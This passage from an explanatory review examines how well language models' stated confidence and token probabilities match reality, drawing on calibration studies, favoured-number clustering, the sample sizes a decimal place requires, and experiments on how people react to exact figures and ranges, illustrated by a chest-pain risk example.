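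The similarity also depended on the prompt. With a different method of finding the two directions, Miao and Ungar measured a similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions were partly opposed. They suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging it. If the same is true of larger models, asking an assistant for advice and a confidence figure in one message may be a bad way to get the figure.

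Miao and Ungar could also control the stated figure by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activity while it writes. Adding the stated-confidence direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on math problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. To correct the figures, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the chance of a right answer for each question, then chose a steering strength that would make the model state roughly that percentage.

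| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These are large improvements, but the new information comes from the probe, and steering only makes the model state it. A developer with access to the model's activity could show users the probe's estimate directly. The steered figures were also averages over 50 replies per question. Nobody has established that much larger models keep the two directions separate in the same way.

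In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) proposes that a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer more than whether the answer is correct. In his experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that a choice would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know".

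Across eight models, including GPT-4o and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, stated confidence predicted whether the model would give or withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe of the model's internal activity just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUC of only 0.66. Steering the part of that activity specific to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer.

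If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below some cutoff, its confidence will be a better predictor of whether it answers than of whether the answer is correct, even if that confidence is an honest estimate of correctness. This could explain the gap, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUC 0.64) but distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (0.49).

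This argument depends on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence a model has about its answer. That is plausible for those four models, whose token probabilities predicted correctness with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. It is less plausible for models that reason before answering, where stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran suggests that uncertainty in these models is spread over the whole chain of reasoning, so the final token reflects only a small part of it.

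All three mechanism studies concern a model's confidence in its answers. When the man asks how likely a heart attack is, the percentage is the answer, so there may be no earlier answer for the model to assess. The results are more relevant to an assistant that writes "I'm 95% confident you should call an ambulance". That figure may mostly show that the model would give the same advice again if asked to reconsider, which is weak evidence that the advice is right.

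### Predicting which answers are right

Early comparisons of the methods disagreed. According to *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than conditional probabilities when closed chat models answered short questions in English, but that results for an open model were mixed. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that agreement among sampled answers was a better guide than stated confidence.

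On medical questions, token probabilities have usually separated right from wrong answers better than stated probabilities. Gu and colleagues compared the two in six open models on five medical datasets, and token probabilities did better in nearly every case. Some models also contradicted their own answers by choosing one of two options and then giving it a probability below 50%, which implies that the other option was more likely.

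Bentegeac and colleagues ran a larger test with nine models and 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The typical rating was between 90 and 100 for every model, although accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%. In the weaker models, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.51 for the smallest, Phi-3-Mini. The token probability of the chosen letter had an AUC of 0.71 for the same model. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model, the AUC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for token probability.

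When GPT-4o's answers were split at the best cutoff for stated confidence, 95% of those above it and 79% of those below it were right. The best cutoff for token probability gave 98% and 66%, so a doctor using it to decide which answers to check would find more of the errors. But that cutoff rounds to 100%, so an answer with a token probability of 99% fell in the group where only 66% were right, and anyone who took the 99% literally would have been misled. For this model, token probability also scored only slightly better overall, with a Brier score of 0.09 compared with 0.10 for stated confidence.

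A developer who wants a token probability must also decide what text the model sees before the answer, and Kim and Kang found that this choice can determine whether token probabilities or stated percentages perform better. They took answers that five open models had written when prompted for a guess and a probability, and calculated how probable the same answers were after that prompt and after the question alone. The average token probability was 0.732 after the original prompt and 0.149 after the question alone.

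The prompt also affected how the token probabilities ranked the answers. Their AUC was 0.757 under the original prompt, better than the 0.702 for stated confidence, but only 0.568 after the bare question. The method with the better AUC clearly switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the method with the better ECE also switched in 8. Two teams using different prompts could thus test the same models on the same answers and reach opposite conclusions about which method is better.

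This problem does not seem to affect Bentegeac and colleagues' result. They read the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer, as Kim and Kang recommend when a model scores its own answers. They also used multiple-choice questions, and with that format Kim and Kang found no switches in which method had the higher AUC.

The advantage of token probabilities may not extend much beyond multiple choice. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, and stated percentages were the worst. When models with eight to twelve billion parameters answered in free text, the average token probability of the answer had an ECE of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for confidence expressed in words. They explain that token probability in free text reflects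 how fluent the wording is more than how likely the answer is to be right. The gap was wider on Miao and Ungar's math problems, where ECEs were 0.68 to 0.75 for token probabilities and 0.15 to 0.36 for stated confidence. An assistant's reply to an emergency is also free text, so a good result on multiple-choice questions would be weak support for using its token probabilities there.

The gap between stated confidence and token probability also depends on language. Grimbly tested seven open models on AfriMMLU, a set of questions that human translators had put into 16 African languages. In those languages, ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. The models were only about half as accurate in the African languages as in English. Part of the gap could come from the separate prompts used for the two measures, which led to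 the same answer on only 73% of the African-language questions. Stated confidence was still worse on the questions where the answers matched, although the difference was small on a second test.

The table gives the AUCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Test | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
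| Kim and Kang, original prompt | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Kim and Kang, bare question | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Grimbly, English | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Grimbly, African languages | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Grimbly also calculated that a model could answer 7.6% of African-language questions if it skipped those with the lowest token probabilities until its error rate was as low as in English. Recalibration, which adjusts the percentages to match observed accuracy, reduced the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left this share essentially unchanged, because it doesn't alter the order in which the answers rank. An assistant that recalibrates its figures for each language could therefore report its average reliability accurately and still fail to identify which answers are wrong.

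### Why a token probability is not a risk

Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to explain why the probability of a word can differ from the probability of an event. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that has only learned to imitate text will give "heads" a probability that reflects how often people write it in such a context, which need not be 70%. Models tend to favor heads even when told that the coin is fair.

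A model trained to predict the next toss correctly should instead predict heads every time, which will make it right 70% of the time. If it predicts heads 70% of the time and tails 30%, it will be right only 58% of the time. The best token probability for "heads" is therefore 100%, although the coin's true probability is 70%. The model should produce the number 70 only if it is asked to report the probability.

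The same applies to the man with the tight chest. If his true risk is 17%, "No" is the right answer for 83% of people like him. A model trained to give the answer most likely to be right should therefore put almost all its probability on "No", which is sensible for a yes-or-no quiz. But normalizing would then give a risk near zero, which would be a dangerous underestimate.

AI assistants probably fall somewhere between imitating text and choosing the best answer. Their first stage of training teaches them to match existing text. Later stages reward good replies, which pushes probability toward the best one, but developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Text is also a biased record of the world. Wagner and Abend mention language models that tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely say that a banana is yellow. Chest pain that turned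 out to be harmless is probably underreported in a similar way.

They conclude that developers who want the probability of an event should have the model state it, unless they train a separate system to estimate probabilities. Sampling yes-or-no answers would not avoid the problem, because it approximates the same token probabilities. The argument is convincing about what each number means, but it does not show that the stated numbers are good estimates, and in Gao and colleagues' experiment they were poor.

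Gao and colleagues used the records of 660 patients at a large US medical center, including vital signs and blood tests. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and heart failure in 11%. Two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, estimated the probability of each condition. The average AUC was 0.509 for stated percentages and 0.499 for token probabilities, so neither method was meaningfully better than chance.

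The token probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337. Every patient effectively got the same 33% for every condition, and the small differences carried no useful information. A developer who looked only at calibration could have missed this. For sepsis, the ECE of the token probabilities was 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional statistical model trained on the same kind of records, because 33% happened to be fairly close to the overall rate. For heart failure, which was much rarer, the ECE rose to 0.21 for one model and 0.25 for the other. Stated percentages were worse, with ECEs between 0.25 and 0.77.

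When Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal activity, using the patients' actual diagnoses, it did almost as well on sepsis as the conventional model. The text descriptions therefore contained enough information to separate many of the patients by diagnosis, but the models' direct answers didn't reflect it.

Both models are now old, and neither was among the strongest even in 2025. Ay and colleagues' test of GPT-5.5 had much more encouraging results for stated percentages, but it didn't include token probabilities, so we don't know whether those would have done better. Two other tests used small models. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports poor calibration for predictions about individual cases across 31 datasets, with a median ECE of 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B.

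The clearest recent evidence on token probabilities comes from *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026), which tested a nine-billion-parameter open model that answers structured questions with probabilities and writes no text. Its answer confidence was well calibrated on three sets of medical questions, with ECEs of 0.028 to 0.063. Lee and colleagues also gave the model records from patients' first 24 hours in hospital and asked whether each patient would die there. It ranked the patients very well, with an AUC of 0.926, slightly better than the 0.902 of a conventional model trained for the task. They had adapted their model on notes from the same hospital database, which may have helped.

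The percentages themselves were far too high. The average predicted risk of death was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.286, equal to the difference between those two figures, so nearly all the error came from overestimating the risk. This is the clearest sign that good calibration on exam questions does little to predict calibration on patients. The risk of death depends on who is in the hospital, and the model did not account for the local death rate.

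Lee and colleagues largely fixed the problem with a two-number correction fitted to 50 to 200 patients with known outcomes. It reduced the ECE to 0.007 without changing how the model ranked patients. At a death rate of 2.6%, a random sample of 200 patients would include only about five deaths, so the correction probably works mainly by lowering the average predicted risk. That may be enough when the model already ranks patients well, as this one did. It would not have helped the models in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because after correction they would have given everyone the average rate.

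A hospital can make this kind of correction because it knows which patients died. An assistant's developer usually doesn't know whether the man with the tight chest was having a heart attack, or even whether he called the ambulance. The developer could use a rate from published studies instead, but that brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

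## How many digits an estimate can support

A tester can check whether the man's 17.3% is too exact without knowing whether he had a heart attack. The tester asks the model the question again, works out how many past cases the last digit would require, and looks at which numbers the model gives other people. The figure needs rounding if it fails any of these checks, but it can still be wrong if it passes them all.

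### Repeating and rewording the question

Each repeat of the question needs a new chat, because a model may copy an earlier answer from the same chat. The wording should vary too, as long as the facts stay the same. For example, "My chest has felt tight for twenty minutes" can become "I've had a tight feeling in my chest for the last twenty minutes". Changing "tight" to "crushing" would alter the evidence, so the risk estimate should change too.

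Suppose the tester collects 20 answers, ten to the man's own message and one to each of ten rewordings.

| Message | Answers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Same message ten times | 15.9%, 16.2%, 16.8%, 17.2%, 17.3%, 17.3%, 17.3%, 17.6%, 18.0%, 18.4% |
| Ten rewordings | 11.3%, 12.5%, 14.8%, 15.5%, 16.9%, 18.2%, 19.5%, 21.0%, 22.7%, 24.6% |

Answers to the same message differ by up to 2.5 percentage points, so the decimal place is meaningless. Answers to the reworded messages range from 11.3% to 24.6%, so even "17%" is too exact. All 20 answers lie between 10% and 25%, so the assistant should say something like "roughly 10% to 25%". A tester who had only repeated the original message would have accepted "about 17%". ChatGPT-4 would have failed even this easier test of repeating one message, because its cardiac risk scores for the same patient changed from run to run.

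Real models' answers also tend to vary more when a question is reworded than when it is repeated. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes a test in which four models answered about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times each. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to the same question were more likely to be split, with one right and one wrong, if the wording differed. For Qwen-3 8B on questions about common misconceptions, 17.2% of pairs were split when the wording differed and 6.6% when it was the same.

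The wording of a problem can also change the percentage a model gives. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four models problems that stated either the success rates of two groups or the equivalent failure rates. The correct answer was the same either way, but the models' answers differed by 9.2 points on average.

Some models pass the plain repetition test too easily, because a model can repeat an answer consistently even when little evidence supports it. Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, to zero. At that setting, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) put 499 emergency cases to Gemini 3 Flash twice, and the urgency level changed in only two.

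An exact figure therefore needs to be repeatable, but repeatability isn't enough, since a model can give the same wrong number every time. *ALLMTS* (2026) compares ways of using a language model for triage, with ten runs on each of 50 scenarios. Two of the methods were almost equally consistent, scoring 0.974 and 0.970 out of 1. But one was right on all ten runs in 47 scenarios, while the other was right on all ten in only 43 and wrong on all ten in one. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* also reports that models' consistency and calibration are only loosely related.

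### How many past cases a digit needs

Even a perfectly steady model can't be more exact than its evidence. If a share p of n similar past cases had the event, the 95% margin of error is h = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives the number of cases that a chosen margin requires:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

The table applies this to a risk of 17%.

| Margin of error | Cases needed | What the margin would justify |
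|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 54 | "Between 7% and 27%" |
| 1 point | 5,400 | "Between 16% and 18%" |
| 0.5 points | 21,700 | A whole percentage |
| 0.05 points | 2.2 million | One decimal place |

Each additional digit requires 100 times as many cases, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. Even if all 10,033 patients in the Danish ambulance study had closely resembled the man, the margin would have been about 0.7 percentage points, slightly too wide to justify giving the risk to the nearest whole percent.

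Besides sampling error, an estimate is uncertain because the reference class may be a poor match for the present case and because analysts can reach different figures from the same past cases. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five kinds of statistical model from the same six facts about 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The overall rate of 19% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84, but one patient's estimated risk was 3% in one model and 37% in another.

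That example overstates the problem somewhat, because the 3% came from the model with the lowest AUC, which was also poorly calibrated. The two best-calibrated models gave 36% and 37%. But another patient received estimates of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8% from three models that all had an AUC of 0.84. The action threshold was 2%, so the choice of model could have changed that patient's care.

*The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimates that 3.8 million patients in England could be wrongly classified as needing statins, depending on the model. Most of that number depends on whether the model allows for changes in the rate of cardiovascular disease over time.

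Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in the equation gives 4.7%. Both calculations are defensible, yet they could lead to opposite advice, so it would be more useful to tell him that his risk is close to his threshold.

The formula also applies only if somebody has counted the cases and the assistant is using that count. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on real-world frequencies, such as how common diabetes is among people of a given age, sex and weight, and rated their knowledge "quite poor". Newer models, or ones that can search the literature, may do better. But there is no good reason to accept the decimal in an assistant's 17.3% if it can't name the group of patients the figure comes from.

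### The numbers models prefer

When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they use some numbers far more than others. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge questions, math problems and questions about common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence in each answer. Each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings.

| Model | Favorite value | Share of ratings | Accuracy at that value | Values used, out of 101 |
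|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 19 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 15 |

GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the grade-school math problems, which is surprisingly low, so the accuracy figures may not be typical. The clustering is more convincing because it appeared in every model and on every set of questions.

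Unusual scales reduced the clustering but didn't remove it. On a scale from 0 to 73, the share of GPT-5.2's ratings that were multiples of five fell from 94% to 77%. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings were well outside the permitted range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models' ratings still clustered near the top. Dai and Wang also found that, in two open models, multiples of five received over 92% of the probability among the most likely number tokens.

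A scale from 0 to 20 worked best for confidence ratings. It reduced GPT-5.2's expected calibration error from 0.08 to 0.05, and every model's ratings became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Each step on that scale equals five percentage points, and the models rarely made finer distinctions, so they lost little. But the result may not extend to risk estimates. When Jhang had models calculate the probability of an event on scales from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, their average error was 6.8 to 11.5 points larger than on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

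*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports similar clustering. When Qwen3-32B classified film-review sentences as positive or negative, it used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern. Such clustering makes it hard to set a cutoff for which answers to trust. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% meant setting aside 39.7%, because no cutoff fell in between.

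They then used the token probabilities of the digits to make the ratings finer. If a model writes "95" after giving the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the tens contribute 87 instead of 90. The second digit works the same way. Across four datasets, this raised the number of distinct values per dataset from at most 12 to at least 630. The developer in the example would now have to set aside only 28.1% of the answers. But the ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234, so the extra digits helped rank the answers but did almost nothing for calibration.

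Both studies measured answer confidence, but clustering also occurs in medicine and in risk estimates. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, models' confidence took only 5 to 14 distinct values. One model's patient-risk estimates in *TRIAGE* clustered similarly.

An "85%" from a model therefore probably reflects both the case and the model's habit of giving certain numbers. In Dai and Wang's test, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.88, so a higher rating did indicate that an answer was more likely to be right, but the exact number was much less informative. A tester can check for this habit by describing patients whose risks clearly differ and seeing whether the model's figures differ too.

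Round numbers alone don't prove that a forecaster is guessing. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) analyzed 888,328 human forecasts about world politics, of which 74% were multiples of five. To test how much detail was useful, they rounded the forecasts to the middle of equal-width bins and rescored them. On the average question, about six bins were enough to avoid a detectable loss of accuracy. The best forecasters, known as superforecasters, needed about 11 bins, each roughly nine percentage points wide. Smaller losses could have gone undetected, so people may be able to make finer distinctions than these. A developer who knows the outcomes could run the same test on an assistant's estimates.

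### Very small probabilities

Rounding 17.3% to 17%, or even 20%, hardly changes the message. Rounding 0.1% to 0% implies that the event can't happen, and rounding it to 1% overstates the risk tenfold. If a million people asked about a symptom that carries a 0.1% risk of a condition, 1,000 of them would have it, but a reply of "1%" would imply 10,000.

The difference between a 0.1% risk and a 1% risk is clearer as a ratio than in percentage points. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds 0.9 points, as does going from 50% to 50.9%, but the first change multiplies the risk by ten and the second raises it by less than 2%. In *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, niplav (2023) argues for measuring precision on a scale based on odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Equal steps on that scale multiply the odds by the same amount, so 0.1% and 1% are well apart on it.

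The sample-size formula can mislead in the same way. At a risk of 0.1%, a margin of one point takes only 38 cases, but the range would include zero and 1%. Narrowing the range to between 0.05% and 0.15% takes about 15,400 cases. If none of the past cases had the event, an analyst would still need about 3,000 cases to rule out a risk above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

An assistant with that much evidence could say "about 1 in 1,000", and one with less could give an upper limit, such as "less than 1 in 100". Dai and Wang's scale from 0 to 20 would be a bad choice here, because its lowest step above zero is 5%.

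Fine distinctions between low probabilities are useful only if the forecaster has the knowledge to support them. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' estimates into seven equal bins, the Brier score worsened by 86% on average for estimates below about 14%, compared with 2% for those near 50%. The 86% figure is so large partly because the original errors were very small. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding of low estimates slightly improved the median score.

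### Averaging several estimates

Averaging reduces errors that differ from one answer to the next. In the invented example, the ten rewordings produced answers up to 13 percentage points apart that averaged 17.7%. Another ten rewordings would usually produce an average within about four points of that. But if the model overestimates the risk however the man describes it, the average will also be too high.

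Averaging several answers helps less when they share errors. If five answers have equally large, independent errors, averaging them cuts the typical error by 55%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five answers cuts it by only 8%, and averaging an unlimited number would cut it by only 11%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which collected estimates from 15 models on 254 forecasting questions, explains the value of a diverse group in the same way.

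More answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from different models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that leading models' forecasts are highly correlated. When limited to five forecasts per question, dividing them among four models worked best. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest of the four to replace because its forecasts were less like the others'.

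Asking one model for several estimates in a single reply is cheaper but unreliable. Jhang tried this on problems that required models to combine a base rate with the accuracy of a test, and on problems worded as success or failure rates. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Instruction | Base-rate problems | Success and failure problems |
|---|---|---|
| Give one estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 |
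| Give five estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Give five estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Work through the arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Asking for five estimates made one kind of error worse and nearly eliminated the other. Working through the arithmetic was best for both, but the man's message, unlike these problems, doesn't include all the necessary numbers.

Averaging can also create false precision. In another of Jhang's examples, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a statement a 2% chance of being true when asked for one estimate. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The three decimal places came entirely from the multiplication, so a developer who averages estimates should round the result before showing it.

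## How people respond to exact figures and ranges

An assistant that says "roughly 10% to 25%" instead of "17.3%" is more honest about its uncertainty, but a man with a tight chest might trust its answer less. Psychologists have found that people often take an exact number as a sign that the speaker is confident. With health risks, though, decimals seem to make a figure slightly less believable, and adding a range lowers trust only a little. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were calm and had time to read.

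### Exactness as a sign of confidence

The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer. In the first, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers had two decimal places, such as 20.85 miles, and others were whole numbers, such as 21 miles. The volunteers thought the people who gave more digits were more confident. In the second, volunteers guessed prices in a game like the TV show *The Price Is Right*, with suggestions from an audience. They preferred suggestions like $63 to round ones like $60.

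Neither experiment shows that the more exact advisers knew more. Anyone can add a decimal place, so a reader who treats exactness as a sign of knowledge is easy to mislead, whether or not the writer intends it.

In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) attribute the effect to the unwritten rules of conversation. Listeners normally assume that speakers give as much detail as is useful and say only what they have grounds for, so someone who says "$29.75" instead of "$30" presumably has a reason. If this explanation is right, exactness should stop mattering once the listener doubts the speaker. Zhang and Schwarz had already found this in earlier experiments, where precise quantities, such as "120 minutes" instead of "2 hours", lost their extra influence when the speaker seemed untrustworthy, self-interested or ignorant of the subject.

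In a 2013 experiment, researchers told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive, either $29.75 or $30, and asked them to guess what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from a retailer, people guessed $4.70 below the exact price and $8.20 below the round one. When they were told that a computer program had averaged the prices at three shops, the gaps were $8.10 for the exact price and $7.60 for the round one, which is no real difference.

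It is hard to say whether an AI assistant is more like the retailer or the computer program in the experiment. It is also a program, but it answers a person's own question in full sentences, while the one in the experiment only displayed an average. People may also have assumed that the program never rounded, so that its "$30" looked as exact as "$29.75". If people assume the same of assistants, rounding 17.3% to 17% wouldn't show them that the figure is uncertain. The experiment had fewer than 30 people in each of its four groups, so the difference between retailer and computer could also be partly due to chance.

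A second experiment suggests that exactness matters only when small differences seem relevant. Participants read that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting accuracy made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. Those who saw 50.2% guessed 47.3% for the player ranked eighth, while those who saw 50% guessed 41.0%. Guesses for the player ranked 108th did not differ significantly. A decimal in a risk estimate might similarly suggest that the man's decision depends on the difference between 17% and 18%, though it almost certainly doesn't.

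### Whole numbers and decimals in health risks

The largest experiment on decimals in risk estimates had the opposite result. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) asked 3,422 US adults to imagine using a website that calculated their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. Each person received a random result close to 2%, with up to three decimal places. The figures with decimals were slightly above 2% in half the groups, such as 2.133%, and slightly below in the other half, such as 1.867%. About ten minutes later, after an unrelated survey, participants tried to recall their figure.

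| Decimal places | Average believability (1 to 6) | Rated it highly believable | Recalled it exactly | Recalled it roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.35 | 52% | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 4.24 | 45% | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | 4.21 | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 4.19 | 42% | 43% | 94% |

Whole numbers did best on every measure. Exact recall is a somewhat unfair test, because "2.133" is harder to remember than "2". When answers within 50% of the original value counted as correct (about 1% to 3% for a 2% risk), the advantage of whole numbers was only one or two percentage points. Figures with decimals also felt slightly larger. The effects were all small, but since decimals brought no clear benefit, even a small disadvantage is reason enough to drop them. The results did not depend on how comfortable people were with numbers.

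The conflict with the earlier experiments may arise partly because seeming expert and being believable are different things. Witteman and colleagues also gave each participant a second estimate with a different number of decimals and asked them to compare the two. Most (80%) found the estimates equally believable, while 11% found the one with fewer decimals more believable and 9% the one with more. But when asked which was more scientific, 20% chose the figure with more decimals and 11% the one with fewer.

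The experiments also differed in the source and subject of their figures. The kidney cancer figures came from a calculator, and in Zhang and Schwarz's experiment exactness had no effect when a computer supplied the price. A well-informed person could know a distance or a price exactly, but few people would expect anyone to know their lifetime cancer risk to three decimal places. These explanations are plausible, but none of the experiments tested them against each other. An assistant that writes "17.3%" will most likely sound a bit more expert without making the man any more convinced.

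People may not adopt a risk figure as their own estimate. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information* (Bayne, Fairey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which people without cancer received an estimate of their own risk. Immediately afterwards, 87% could repeat the number exactly, but only 44% had an accurate view of their risk. In one study, 71% of those who remembered their figure believed their real risk was higher. Bayne and colleagues suggest that people use the figure to adjust their existing belief, not to replace it. A man who is convinced he is dying may therefore be told his risk is 17% and still think it is far higher.

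The review gives some evidence that risk figures needn't frighten people. Of 13 trials that measured worry or fear about cancer, ten found no significant change and three found a reduction. But most participants were learning about a disease they might get years later, whereas the man has a symptom now.

### Ranges and admitted uncertainty

Many experts worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying that the estimate was uncertain and could be somewhat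 higher or lower. The table gives their average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without significantly reducing their trust, while the sentence reduced trust in the number by one point. But when the researchers combined all four online experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence reduced it by 0.55. Among 1,531 BBC readers, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust.

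The result also held for a health risk during a crisis. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. All of them read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. One group also saw "range between 10% and 34%", and another read that the percentage was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The range lowered trust in the number slightly at most and did not affect trust in the people who produced it. Kerr and colleagues say the unquantified warning can damage both, and they recommend giving a range where possible. Their figure is almost the same as the man's, and their range is wider than "10% to 25%".

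Lower trust is sometimes appropriate. Someone who learns that a figure could be anywhere from 10% to 34% should rely on it less than on a firm 17%. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly say it is reasonable for readers to trust a number less once they learn it is uncertain. If a format doesn't reduce trust, readers may not have noticed the uncertainty. In the researchers' third experiment, adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it did not make people see the number as uncertain either. An assistant that changes "17.3%" to "an estimated 17.3%" is therefore unlikely to change how readers see the figure.

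Readers may also notice a range without paying much attention to its width. In the second experiment, one group saw a range half as wide as the original and another saw one twice as wide, but the width had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Most people have little sense of what a normal margin for unemployment is, so they may judge the width better when the range is in percentages. If they don't, the man could react much the same way to "16% to 18%" as to "10% to 25%".

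Leaving out the central figure may also lower trust. The third experiment tested several ways of reporting a fall in unemployment. Trust in the number was about the same with "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" as with no range, but about half a point lower with only "between 17,000 and 215,000". This was one comparison with an extremely wide range, but it suggests that "about 17%, possibly anywhere from 10% to 25%" could keep more of the man's trust than the range alone. However, he may remember only the 17%. Bayne and colleagues found no difference in recall between people who received their cancer risk as a single figure, a range or both.

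Average trust can also hide strong disagreement. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which ranges made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants but dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused the less educated women and reduced their trust, while the more educated women generally wanted to see it. Evidence on whether skill with numbers matters is also mixed. In one study in Bayne and colleagues' review, women with a low risk of breast cancer corrected their overestimates more if they were good with numbers, but this skill made no significant difference among women at higher risk.

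### Acting on quantified risks

In survey experiments with national security professionals, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is the opposite of what the experiments were testing for, an objection that exact probabilities make decision makers too bold by making a gamble look like a calculation.

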